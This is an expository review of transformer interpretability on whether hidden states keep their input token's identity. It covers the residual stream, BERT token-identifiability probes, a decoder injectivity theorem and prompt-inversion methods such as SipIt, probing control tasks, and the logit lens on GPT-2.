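# Token identity across transformer layers, and what the logit lens and tuned lens show about it

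## Tokens, positions and the vector that passes through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, items from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then rewrites every vector, and the model computes its predictions from the last layer's output. Since each token has its own series of vectors across the layers, people tend to label the whole series with the input token and speak of, say, "the representation of *Paris* at layer 20".

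Researchers disagree about whether that label still fits at layer 20. Some think the vector still stands for the input token. Others think it soon becomes a prediction of the next token. A third view is that the vector stands for the input token less and less as the prediction forms, at a rate that varies between models and even between words. Judging between these views requires knowing what the architecture does to the vector and what "standing for" a token could mean.

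### From token to prediction

A *decoder* model, such as a GPT model, produces text from left to right. Before the model processes the sentence "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii", a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Real tokenizers often split words, but if each word here is one token, the sentence has six tokens, each at its own *position*, or place in the sequence. If the word "in" appears again at position 40, both occurrences share one vocabulary entry, but the model has a separate column of vectors for each.

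The *embedding matrix* is a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row for "in", and that row becomes the first vector at position 5. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an open-weight decoder with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and vectors of 2,880 numbers each. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the position. Models with rotary position embeddings, such as gpt-oss, use position only when computing attention, so their first vector depends on the token alone.

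Every layer then applies two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions, and the MLP block (a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the *hidden state*, the vector at one position after l layers, and F is what the blocks compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at a position the *residual stream*.

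The short formula hides one thing, which is that the attention part of F also depends on the hidden states at other positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out. An attention block contains several heads. At position 5, a head compares a query vector, computed from the hidden state there, with key vectors computed from the hidden states at positions 1 to 5. It turns the results into weights a(5,j) that sum to one, and then adds to position 5

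Σ a(5,j) · h(j) · W, summed over j = 1 to 5,

where W is a matrix that the head has learned. This is the only step at which information crosses from one position to another, and the usual word for it is *mixing*. The vectors that the head blends are hidden states. At layer 20 the vector at position 1 has already been through nineteen rounds of updates, though position 1 is a special case in a decoder, since it has no earlier positions to draw on. From position 2 onwards every hidden state may contain something of its predecessors.

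Each block works on a normalized copy of the stream. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift (many current models use a variant that skips the subtraction). *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) points out that because normalization leaves the stream itself unchanged in GPT-2's design, a disturbance at one layer carries through additively to the output. The same is true of anything else added to the stream, including the embedding. In gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers of two blocks each, the last hidden state is the input token's embedding plus 72 updates.

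A sum of that many terms can vary widely in size. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) gives this as the reason for normalizing the vector once more after the last layer. The *unembedding matrix*, which has one column for each vocabulary item, then turns the vector into one score, or *logit*, per item. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which yields probabilities. A good model should give "Hawaii" a high probability at position 5.

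A model can use one table for both embedding and unembedding ("tied embeddings") or a separate table for each. In gpt-oss, the embedding and unembedding matrices together hold 1.16 billion parameters, which matches two separate tables of 201,088 by 2,880. Many other models use tied embeddings, although Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) note in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* that this is not common above 70 billion parameters.

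Some recent models also depart from the simple sum. In DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream into several parallel copies, with the update

X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l)).

A combines the copies into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output across the copies, and B mixes the copies with one another. The entries of B are non-negative and its rows and columns each sum to one, so mixing doesn't change the sum of the copies, and that sum still carries the embedding up through the layers. In its first few layers, DeepSeek's model also uses a fixed function of the input token's ID to choose which of the MLP's sub-networks process the vector, so the token's identity affects the computation there without passing through the hidden state.

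### One column, two tokens

A decoder is trained to predict the next token at every position. The target for "Barack" is "Obama", for "born" it is "in", and for "in" it is "Hawaii". Because no position can draw on later ones, the model can make all these predictions in a single pass without access to the answers, which makes training efficient. This training also offsets each column's output from its input by one token. The column at position 5 begins as the embedding of "in", and training pushes it to end as a vector from which the unembedding matrix produces "Hawaii".

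Lys and colleagues conjecture that this offset creates a structural tension between the residual connection, which keeps carrying the input token upward, and the training objective, which may push the hidden state away from it. How much the two conflict should depend on how well the input token predicts the next one. At position 1, "Barack" is excellent evidence for "Obama". At position 5, "in" suggests little more than a place or a date, so the rest of the evidence has to come from "Barack Obama was born".

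The prediction may not need to displace the input token, because the stream could have room for both. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a space in which different layers can store information along different directions, and information stays there until a later block cancels it by adding its negative. A vector of 2,880 numbers could hold the input token "in" along some directions and the prediction "Hawaii" along others. Even if no block cancels the embedding, its share of the vector may shrink, because if later updates are large, the final normalization scales the embedding down along with everything else.

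The other reason is that later positions may need information about the token. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) describes two roles for a token's representation, predicting the output at its own position and preserving what the model needs to build the representations of other tokens. The vector at position 1 has to predict "Obama", but position 5 also needs the name to predict "Hawaii" and can get it only through attention. Training can therefore favour keeping "Barack" available at position 1 for as long as later positions use it. This reason no longer applies after the last attention block, because the remaining steps (the last MLP block, the final normalization and the unembedding matrix) process each position separately.

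The training objective does not determine at which layers the change should happen, if it happens at all. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) notes that training optimizes the final hidden states directly and the intermediate ones only implicitly. Because the updates are additive, earlier researchers had treated the hidden states in a column as successive approximations of the last one. Yom Din and colleagues object that this is too simple, because it assumes that all layers encode information in the same space.

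### Encoder models

*Encoder* models such as BERT are trained on a different target, and much of the early evidence on token identity comes from BERT. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) let every position attend to both sides, which would make next-token prediction pointless because the next token is already in the input. They instead picked 15% of the positions at random and trained the model to predict the original token at each. At a picked position, the model received a mask token 80% of the time, a random token 10% of the time and the original token 10% of the time. BERT's hidden states are therefore never trained to predict the next token, and those above ordinary words usually have no token to predict, since the other 85% of positions have no target. BERT also normalizes the residual stream after each addition, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear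 distance* (2026) describes, so the stream is not a plain running sum.

| Position | Input token | Target in a decoder | Target in an encoder, position 6 masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Barack | Obama | none |
| 2 | Obama | was | none |
| 3 | was | born | none |
| 4 | born | in | none |
| 5 | in | Hawaii | none |
| 6 | Hawaii (the encoder receives the mask token) | whatever follows | Hawaii |

Encoders are still widely used for classification and search. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, count 90 million downloads of BERT's base version in March 2025. They also trained pairs of encoders and decoders on the same data with the same architecture, so that the two models in each pair differ only in attention pattern and objective. When they converted decoders into encoders, they kept the decoder's offset by having the model predict each masked token from the hidden state one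 position earlier. A model with attention in both directions can therefore predict a token from a position other than the token's own.

### The assumption and the practices that rest on it

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) explicitly states the common assumption that a hidden state keeps an identity tied to the input word as it passes through the layers. It lists three practices that rely on this assumption.

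The most familiar practice is to read attention weights as links between words. A diagram may show a thick line from "in" back to "Obama" at layer 20, which readers take to mean that the model has related those two words. But the weight connects two hidden states, and either may by then be a mixture of several words. Some researchers also add up the attention to one position over many layers or heads. That total has a clear meaning only if the position holds much the same thing in each layer. The remaining practice is to train a *probe*, a small model, often just a linear classifier, that predicts some property from hidden states, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds on the vector at position 2, researchers usually conclude that the model has encoded a fact about "Obama". Brunner and colleagues object that nobody has checked how much of "Obama" the vector still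 represents.

They worked on BERT and expected their analysis to extend easily to GPT. The method carries over, but the results may differ because a decoder is trained to predict the next token at each position rather than the token at that position.

### Four ways to correspond to a token

The claim that a hidden state "is still" its token can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own test.

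*Recoverability* means that a trained probe can identify the input token from the hidden state. Brunner and colleagues use a version of this that they call token identifiability. A learned function maps the hidden state back towards the input vectors, and the token is identifiable if the nearest input vector from the same sentence is its own. Choosing among the tokens of one sentence is easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary. A probe may also identify "Obama" at position 2 from traces of "Barack" that attention brought in, so its success does not prove that the original information survived.

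*Readability* is stricter about the tool. The model's own embedding or unembedding matrix must give the token back, with no extra training. Applying the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to an intermediate hidden state is known as the logit lens; the tuned lens first passes the state through a learned correction for each layer. Such readouts produce a full probability distribution, and researchers compare it with the model's final one by means of the *KL divergence*,

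D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log(P(v)/Q(v)), summed over all vocabulary items v.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when the distributions P and Q agree, and grows as Q gives lower probability to items that P favours. It is measured in bits or nats, depending on the base of the logarithm. If the final output P gives "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" one half each, and an intermediate readout Q gives them three quarters and one quarter, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. Swapping P and Q changes it to about 0.19 bits.

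*Contribution* asks how much of a hidden state depends on each input token. The answer needs a stated measure. Brunner and colleagues take the gradient of the hidden state at position j with respect to each input vector, that is, how strongly the state responds to a small change in that input, and divide the size of each gradient by the total:

c(i,j) = ‖∂h(j)/∂x(i)‖ / Σ ‖∂h(j)/∂x(k)‖, summed over all input positions k.

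The shares add up to one. They describe small changes around one particular input, and a different measure can give different shares.

A model *uses* the token information in a hidden state if removing or changing that information changes what the model does. A probe cannot establish this, because it may detect information that no later layer draws on. Deleting a word from the input and recording the change in the output, one of the methods in the primer by Ferrando and colleagues, shows that the word affects the prediction, but not through which layer or position. To find that out, researchers have to alter the hidden state itself.

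A state can pass one of these tests and fail another even in the simplest case. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding matrix. At best, such a model learns which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The vector above "Barack" is just the embedding of "Barack", so the token contributes the whole vector and can be recovered from it (provided no other token has the same row). Yet the unembedding matrix turns that vector into "Obama". Looking up the nearest row of the embedding matrix would return "Barack", so anyone who claims that a token is readable has to specify which matrix they used. Deeper models have the same direct path from embedding to unembedding, so a readout of "Obama" above "Barack" does not by itself show that "Barack" is no longer in the vector.

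With tied embeddings, the model uses one table both to embed the input token and to score the next one. The score for "Obama" after "Barack" is then the dot product of their rows, which is also the score for "Barack" after "Obama". A model with no layers therefore cannot learn that "Obama" follows "Barack" and not the reverse. If the rows are of similar length, the input token tends to get the highest score.

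## The view that hidden states keep the identity of their input token

On this view, the vector above a word keeps that word's identity, even though the layers may add a great deal to it. The architecture gives this view some support, because the residual stream carries the embedding upward and later positions may need to retrieve the word through attention. Stronger support comes from an experiment and a later proof. Brunner and colleagues found that a single matrix can recover most of BERT's input tokens from its last layer. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that two different inputs to a decoder almost never lead to the same hidden state, which would mean that the state retains everything about the input.

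### Recovering the input token from BERT

Brunner and colleagues ran their test on BERT-Base, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. They passed 408 pairs of similarly worded sentences from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) through the model. They recorded each of the 21,723 tokens' input vector and its hidden state after every layer.

For each layer, a function g was trained to turn a hidden state back into the input vector at the same position. Of the data, 70% was used for training, 15% for deciding when to stop and 15% for testing, and all tokens of a pair were kept in the same group. At test time, g receives a hidden state from a text it wasn't trained on, for example the layer 12 hidden state at the position of "strategy", and outputs a vector. Because this vector will rarely match any input vector exactly, it is compared with the input vectors of all the tokens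 in the same pair. If the closest is the one for "strategy" at that position, the token counts as identified. A pair has 58 tokens on average, so random guessing would succeed 1.7% of the time.

As a baseline, they left out g and looked up the hidden state itself. This worked well up to about layer 4, after which the success rate fell steadily. In the first third of the network, then, most vectors are still closer to their own starting point than to any other in the text. Higher up, the lookup needs help, but not much. The simplest g in the experiment was a linear map,

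g(e) = W·e,

where e is the hidden state and W is a learned matrix of 768 by 768 numbers. It identified 93% of the tokens at the last layer when the lookup used cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. A small neural network in place of W did about as well. (The tuned lens learns a map of much the same form, but trains it to match the model's final output instead of the input.)

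Cosine distance worked better than Euclidean distance, so Brunner and colleagues conjectured that BERT encodes a token's identity mostly in the direction of its vector. They found some further support when they looked up each hidden state among those of the layer below. Fine-tuning BERT on a classification task made the Euclidean lookup much less reliable at the last layer but barely affected the cosine lookup.

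They also tested whether a map trained on one layer works on the others. The accuracy of the map from layer 1 fell quickly on higher layers, dropping below 70% at layers 11 and 12. The map from layer 12 identified 94% of tokens on its own layer and did even better on almost every lower layer. A map from layer 6 worked well on the layers below it and less well on those above. This is possibly because early hidden states contain many clues to the token, some of which later layers overwrite. A map trained at layer 1 may rely on clues that later disappear, while a map trained at layer 12 can use only the clues that survive, which were present from the beginning.

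The smooth pattern breaks at the top of the network, where even a map from layer 11 did markedly worse on layer 12. Brunner and colleagues suspect that the cause is BERT's second training task, in which the model predicts whether one sentence follows another. That task uses only the vector above a special token at the start of the text, so it does not train the last layer to keep the other tokens intact.

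The best evidence that a hidden state keeps the identity of its input token comes from a variation on the experiment, in which linear maps were trained to recover a neighbouring token, one to three places to the left or right, from the same hidden state. These maps had some success, which shows that the state also contains information about its neighbours. But they did far worse than the maps for the token at the same position, and the success rate fell with distance and with depth. So a linear map can recover a token from BERT's hidden state at that token's position better than from the hidden states nearby.

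Results on two other datasets were similar. Brunner and colleagues write in their abstract that input tokens retain their identity "to a large degree" across the model, but they add in the introduction that this assumption does not always hold in the last layers.

### What the map may be reading besides the word

The 93% figure comes from a choice among 58 candidates on average, while BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. A reconstructed vector that is closest to "strategy" among the tokens in its own text could be even closer to "strategies", "plan" or "policy" if these were also candidates.

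A more serious problem is that the map's target contains more than the word. BERT's input vector is the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and a segment embedding, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second sentence. Every candidate in the lookup has a different position, so a map that recovered only the position could pick the right vector every time.

This is a practical problem with this corpus because the two sentences in a pair repeat much of each other's wording. In one pair, both sentences contain "pie business" and "growth strategy". The two input vectors for "pie" have the same token embedding, so knowing the word doesn't help to tell them apart. To score highly on such pairs, the map must also recover something about the token's position, or at least which sentence it was in. The 93% therefore reflects a mixture of word identity and location.

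Brunner and colleagues reply to the point about position by citing *Open Sesame* (2019), in which Lin, Tan and Frank showed that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. Since tokens remain identifiable far above that layer, they conclude that BERT does not rely on position alone. Position therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, but we can't tell from this how much it does explain, because a map trained to recover the position may make good use of the positional information that remains.

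Later work on probes suggests how to separate the two. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well by using position alone. The paper therefore includes a control that shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control. A comparable test for BERT would give every candidate in the lookup the same position and segment embeddings, so that they differed only by word.

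Some of the trained map's success may also come from what it learned in training rather than from the hidden state. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines this problem for grammatical properties. A probe that labels "Obama" as a noun may be using grammatical information in the hidden state, or it may be identifying the word and applying a label it memorized in training. To measure how easily a probe can do the latter, the paper introduces *control tasks*, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Obama" might always count as a preposition, for example. Because the labels are random, grammatical information doesn't help, and the probe has to identify each word and memorize its label.

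Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They measured it on ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates BERT. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the larger probe does nearly as well on random labels, its high accuracy on real ones is weak evidence about grammar. Researchers still use this check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as a baseline for probing. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed an alternative that measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, without requiring the same tuning of the probe.

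When the question is token identity, however, the control task takes on a different meaning. The shortcut that worried Hewitt and Liang is recognizing the word, and in the identifiability experiment recognizing the word is the goal. High accuracy on a control task is then evidence that the token is recoverable. Subtracting selectivity from real-task accuracy gives the following control accuracies for the model they studied:

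| Hidden states | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 75.7% | 95.5% |
| ELMo, first layer | 71.2% | 92.8% |
| ELMo, second layer | 65.2% | 88.2% |

The word is harder to identify in ELMo's second layer than in its first, but much of the information about it remains. ELMo is not a transformer and has only these two layers above its word vectors, so the comparison is loose.

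*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one label in a control task, so the best strategy is pure memorization. This is a problem when studying grammar, but it makes control tasks useful for studying word identity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, although other tests had suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper concludes that accuracy on control tasks may reflect information in the representation as well as the capacity of the probe.

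The linear map that Brunner and colleagues used had limited capacity to memorize, because each of its 768 outputs is a weighted sum with 768 weights, fitted to about 15,000 tokens. More training data would probably not have changed the results much. A nonlinear map for layer 11, tested with the less favourable Euclidean distance, reached 74% with half of the training data, 80% with four fifths and 82% with all of it. But frequent words appear in both the training and the test texts, and the linear map may have learned these individually. Separate results for words absent from the training data would show how far it generalizes.

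Finally, BERT is a favourable case for this view. The positions scored in its training show the original token as often as a random one. When a scored position shows an ordinary word, that word is therefore the correct answer about half of the time, and the input does not mark whether it is the original or a random replacement. Training thus directly rewards BERT for keeping the input token available at its own position. Decoder training has no such direct reward, because the target is always the next token.

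### Different inputs lead to different states

Nikolaou and colleagues' result concerns decoders and does not use a probe. A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. Many parts of a transformer are not injective. For example, layer normalization discards the mean and scale of a vector, so it maps many vectors to the same one. A deep stack of such parts might therefore give the same output for different inputs.

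The theorem shows that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different hidden states at their last token after the last layer. It applies to a decoder with a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum length, and only to inputs that are sequences of tokens, not arbitrary vectors. Training must start from random parameters drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and run for a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The components must also be *real-analytic*, meaning that around any point they equal a convergent power series. Exponentials and the common GELU activation have this property.

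The proof begins with two prompts s and s′ and treats the model's parameters θ as the variable. Let r(s; θ) be the last hidden state for prompt s, and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts *collide*, meaning that they share a hidden state, exactly when h(θ) = 0. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a distribution with a density has probability zero of hitting. For example, sin(x) is zero only at isolated points. This can fail for functions that aren't real-analytic, such as the ReLU activation max(0, x), which is zero for every negative x but not everywhere.

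To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one parameter setting that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, like "was born in" and "was born at", one can switch off the blocks, leaving only the embedding and the position, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they differ earlier, like "Barack Obama was born in" and "Michelle Obama was born in", one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies information about the token there. These settings need not resemble a useful model. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the union of finitely many sets of measure zero has measure zero, so a random initialization avoids all collisions with probability 1.

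If the probability of a collision was zero before a gradient descent step, the step has zero probability of moving the parameters into the bad set. The step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this update is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero. It can therefore stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume.

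One can construct exceptions by hand, most simply by giving two tokens the same row in the embedding matrix. The proof's assumptions also differ from how companies train models. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to each layer separately and to optimizers such as Adam, but its proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates. Computers also store parameters as values on a finite grid, where an argument about sets of measure zero does not strictly apply. Because of these gaps, evidence about real models has to come from tests.

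Nikolaou and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Gemma 3 in several sizes, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories-33M. They sampled 100,000 prompts, compared the last-token states of all pairs (about 5 billion comparisons) and counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. They then searched GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B more thoroughly where a collision seemed most likely, by taking the ten prompts with the closest states, appending every token in the vocabulary to each, and comparing all the results. They again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

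Von Strauss finds no collisions among prompts drawn from 100,000 other texts, but stresses that samples of this size cover a tiny part of all possible prompts. Von Strauss also finds that the distances between prompts' vectors grow mainly because the vectors get longer, and that these distances stay roughly stable across layers after rescaling. Deeper layers therefore don't separate prompts meaningfully better.

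How much room there is for error depends on the *margin* m, the smallest distance between any two states in a set. von Strauss proves that the states remain distinct under any disturbance smaller than m/2. If one rounds each of the d numbers in a vector to a multiple of δ, no collision can occur as long as

δ < m/√d.

With the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the guarantee requires a δ below about 0.000016 at the first layer and about 0.01 at the last. Coarser rounding may also avoid collisions, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. In experiments on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, rounding the hidden states to 8 bits produced no collisions, while rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit *weights*, but quantizing the weights changes the function that the model computes without rounding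 its hidden states to a coarse grid.

### Rebuilding the prompt from its hidden states

If every prompt has its own hidden state, one can in principle recover the prompt from the state. Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm for this, SipIt, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states at all positions of one layer.

Suppose someone has intercepted the layer-20 states for "Barack Obama was born in". The state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SipIt runs the model up to layer 20 on one candidate token from the vocabulary after another until the result matches the intercepted state to within a small tolerance. This happens at "Barack". The state at position 2 depends on the first two tokens, and the first is now known, so SipIt runs the model on "Barack" followed by each candidate until the state matches, which happens at "Obama". It repeats this for each position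 up to "in".

For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T·V trials, whereas testing whole prompts would take V to the power T. SipIt needs far fewer because it uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with about 65 minutes when candidates were tried in random order. Ten of the prompts were random tokens, so the method does not depend on the text making sense. SipIt was also always correct with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at 4-bit weights, and tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

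SipIt requires the hidden states at all positions, which restricts when it can be used. By the theorem, the state above "in" alone determines the entire prompt, but SipIt cannot recover the prompt from that state alone, because it needs the preceding tokens, "Barack Obama was born", to test candidates for the fifth position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from a single state to future work.

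Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, study a slower variant that reveals more about where recovery is difficult. They also work through the prompt position by position, using the last-layer states of GPT-2 small. At each position, they start from an arbitrary input vector, rather than testing real tokens, and adjust it by gradient descent until the model's output there approaches the target state. They then look up the rows of the embedding matrix nearest to the adjusted vector, run the model on these candidates in order of distance, and accept the first that reproduces the target. If none does, they take the nearest one and move on, and the error affects all later positions.

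Success depends heavily on the amount of computation. On 10-token prompts from a web corpus, a quick version with 600 steps and 100 candidates recovered 35% of prompts exactly. With 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates the figure was 66.9%, and with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates it was 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the last increase to the larger number of candidates. That can only be part of the explanation, because separate runs with 2,000 steps and only 2,000 candidates reached 84%. Since 10,000 candidates are about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, at the best setting the gradient search narrows down the options and the model's forward pass determines the final choice.

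They also ran SipIt on the same prompts as their own method:

| Method, on the same 100 prompts | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, 1,000 steps | 73% | 17.8 |
| Gradient search, 2,000 steps | 96% | 30.6 |
| SipIt | 100% | 0.65 |

The tokens that the gradient search most often got wrong include "the", the comma, "and" and "of", while names, technical terms and digits rarely caused errors. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the embedding matrix, where common function words lie so close together that a small inaccuracy is enough to land on a neighbour. The token "in" is therefore harder for the search to recover from its hidden state than "Obama", even though the theorem applies equally to both.

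### What distinct states establish about a token

If no two inputs share a hidden state, then a function from states back to inputs exists. It might be nothing more than an enormous table that lists every state with its prompt. In that minimal sense, the input token is recoverable at every position of a decoder. This answers the claim that the layers destroy the token, and it holds for the whole vocabulary, whereas the lookup in BERT only had to choose among the tokens of one text. (Encoders such as BERT lie outside the theorem, as Słowikowski and Majewski point out.)

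But the theorem applies equally to every token in the prompt, not just the one at the state's own position. The state above "in" differs from the state for every other prompt, including "Michelle Obama was born in", so it identifies "Barack" as surely as "in". By the same reasoning, one could call it the representation of any of the five words. The claim that a vector belongs to its own word needs evidence that this word stands out from the others, such as the comparison with neighbouring tokens in BERT. The theorem also applies to an untrained network with random weights, so injectivity is not evidence that training has preserved the token for a purpose.

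It also places no lower limit on the size of the difference between two states. Consider "Barack Obama was born in" and "Barack Obama's birthplace is". Suppose that a model computed the same prediction vector p for both and added one thousandth of the last token's embedding. The states would then be

p + 0.001·x(in) and p + 0.001·x(is).

The two states are distinct, and a search could tell them apart if the numbers were precise enough. But the token would fail each of the other tests. It would not be readable, because the unembedding matrix would turn both states into "Hawaii". Its contribution through the added term would be tiny, and the model would make no use of that term, since deleting it would leave the prediction practically unchanged. Real hidden states are unlikely to be this extreme, and the token is much easier to find in BERT, but injectivity alone cannot exclude such a case.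 Even in BERT, Brunner and colleagues found that most of a hidden state, by their gradient measure, comes from other tokens.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue more broadly that when a probe fails, the information cannot have been missing, and that injectivity gives probing and causal analysis a sound foundation. The point about failure follows from the theorem, at least for a probe that reads the states with enough precision. But the theorem also weakens the evidence from successful probes. Hewitt and Liang had already observed that if a representation loses nothing, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Such a probe could in principle recover the input token from every layer of a decoder, whether or not the model still uses it. A probe's success is therefore informative only to the extent that the probe is restricted, for example to a linear map.

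## The view that the input is soon replaced by a prediction, and the logit lens

A hidden state can differ for every prompt and still look nothing like its input token. According to the opposing view, a decoder turns the vector above a word into a guess at the next word within the first layer or so, and the remaining layers improve that guess. The vector above "in" would soon represent something like "a place name", and the label "in" would only mark where the vector started.

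The main evidence for this view comes from the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in the post *interpreting GPT* (2020). The lens applies the model's unembedding matrix to intermediate hidden states, so it needs no training. A reader later pointed out that a paper on BERT had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

### Setting the later updates to zero

Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the last hidden state equals any earlier one plus all the updates that follow. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, use this to write the output of a model with L layers as

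logits = Norm[h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L−1))] · U,

where Norm is the final normalization and U is the unembedding matrix. The equation is exact for every layer l. The logit lens sets all the updates after layer l to zero:

LogitLens(h(l)) = Norm[h(l)] · U.

At the last layer, the logit lens has no remaining layers to skip, so it gives the model's real output. At layer 20 of a 36-layer model, it gives the output that would result if the remaining 16 layers added nothing. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) says it uses the logit lens for this reason, because it studies how close each hidden state is to one that already yields the answer, rather than what later layers would do with it.

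The model never computes these intermediate outputs itself, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that they make sense. For example, nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer starts by rotating the vector. The rotation would lose no information, and later layers could correct for it, but applying the unembedding matrix to the intermediate vectors would produce nonsense.

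The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't work like this. Because each layer only adds to the vector, directions keep their meaning from layer to layer unless training favours changing them. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large change. If one layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is proportional to 1² = 1, but if ten layers each make a tenth of the change, the total penalty is proportional to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. These arguments make a shared code across layers plausible, but they apply to most transformers, and the logit lens works badly on some of them.

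### How to read the grid

For a whole text, the lens gives one probability distribution per layer and position. Researchers usually show these as a grid, with the input tokens along the bottom and the layers stacked above them. Each cell shows the token with the highest score. The cell's colour shows a number, which may be the logit, the probability, the rank of some token or the entropy (how spread out the distribution is). In the plots in *interpreting GPT*, the correct next tokens run along the top, and an outline marks each cell whose top token matches the model's final prediction.

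In a logit lens table for "Barack Obama was born in", each cell in the column above the last token, "in", shows the top token at one layer. If the cells show "in" for the first ten layers, the input token is still readable with the unembedding matrix. If they show "the", then "Chicago", then "Hawaii", a prediction is forming. They may also show an unrelated fragment such as "lenker", which has no obvious interpretation.

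Each cell in the grid shows only the top token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The grid would look the same if the input token ranked second, or if the vector encoded it along directions that the unembedding matrix hardly responds to. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

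### Early guesses in GPT-2

The original post uses the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its example text comes from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the lens gives "million" at the early layers and a comma at the later ones, although the text continues with "billion". After "an aut", it first gives "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "GPT-3, an", its early outputs include "enormous" and "massive".

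A typical column in a logit lens plot starts with nonsense, moves on to words of the right part of speech or style, and ends with better guesses, though some columns skip a stage. nostalgebraist writes that the early readouts "almost never look like the input". By the middle layers, the token the model finally ranks first is usually already near the top. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a 12-layer GPT-2, where the correct next token tends to appear around the middle layers and then gains probability.

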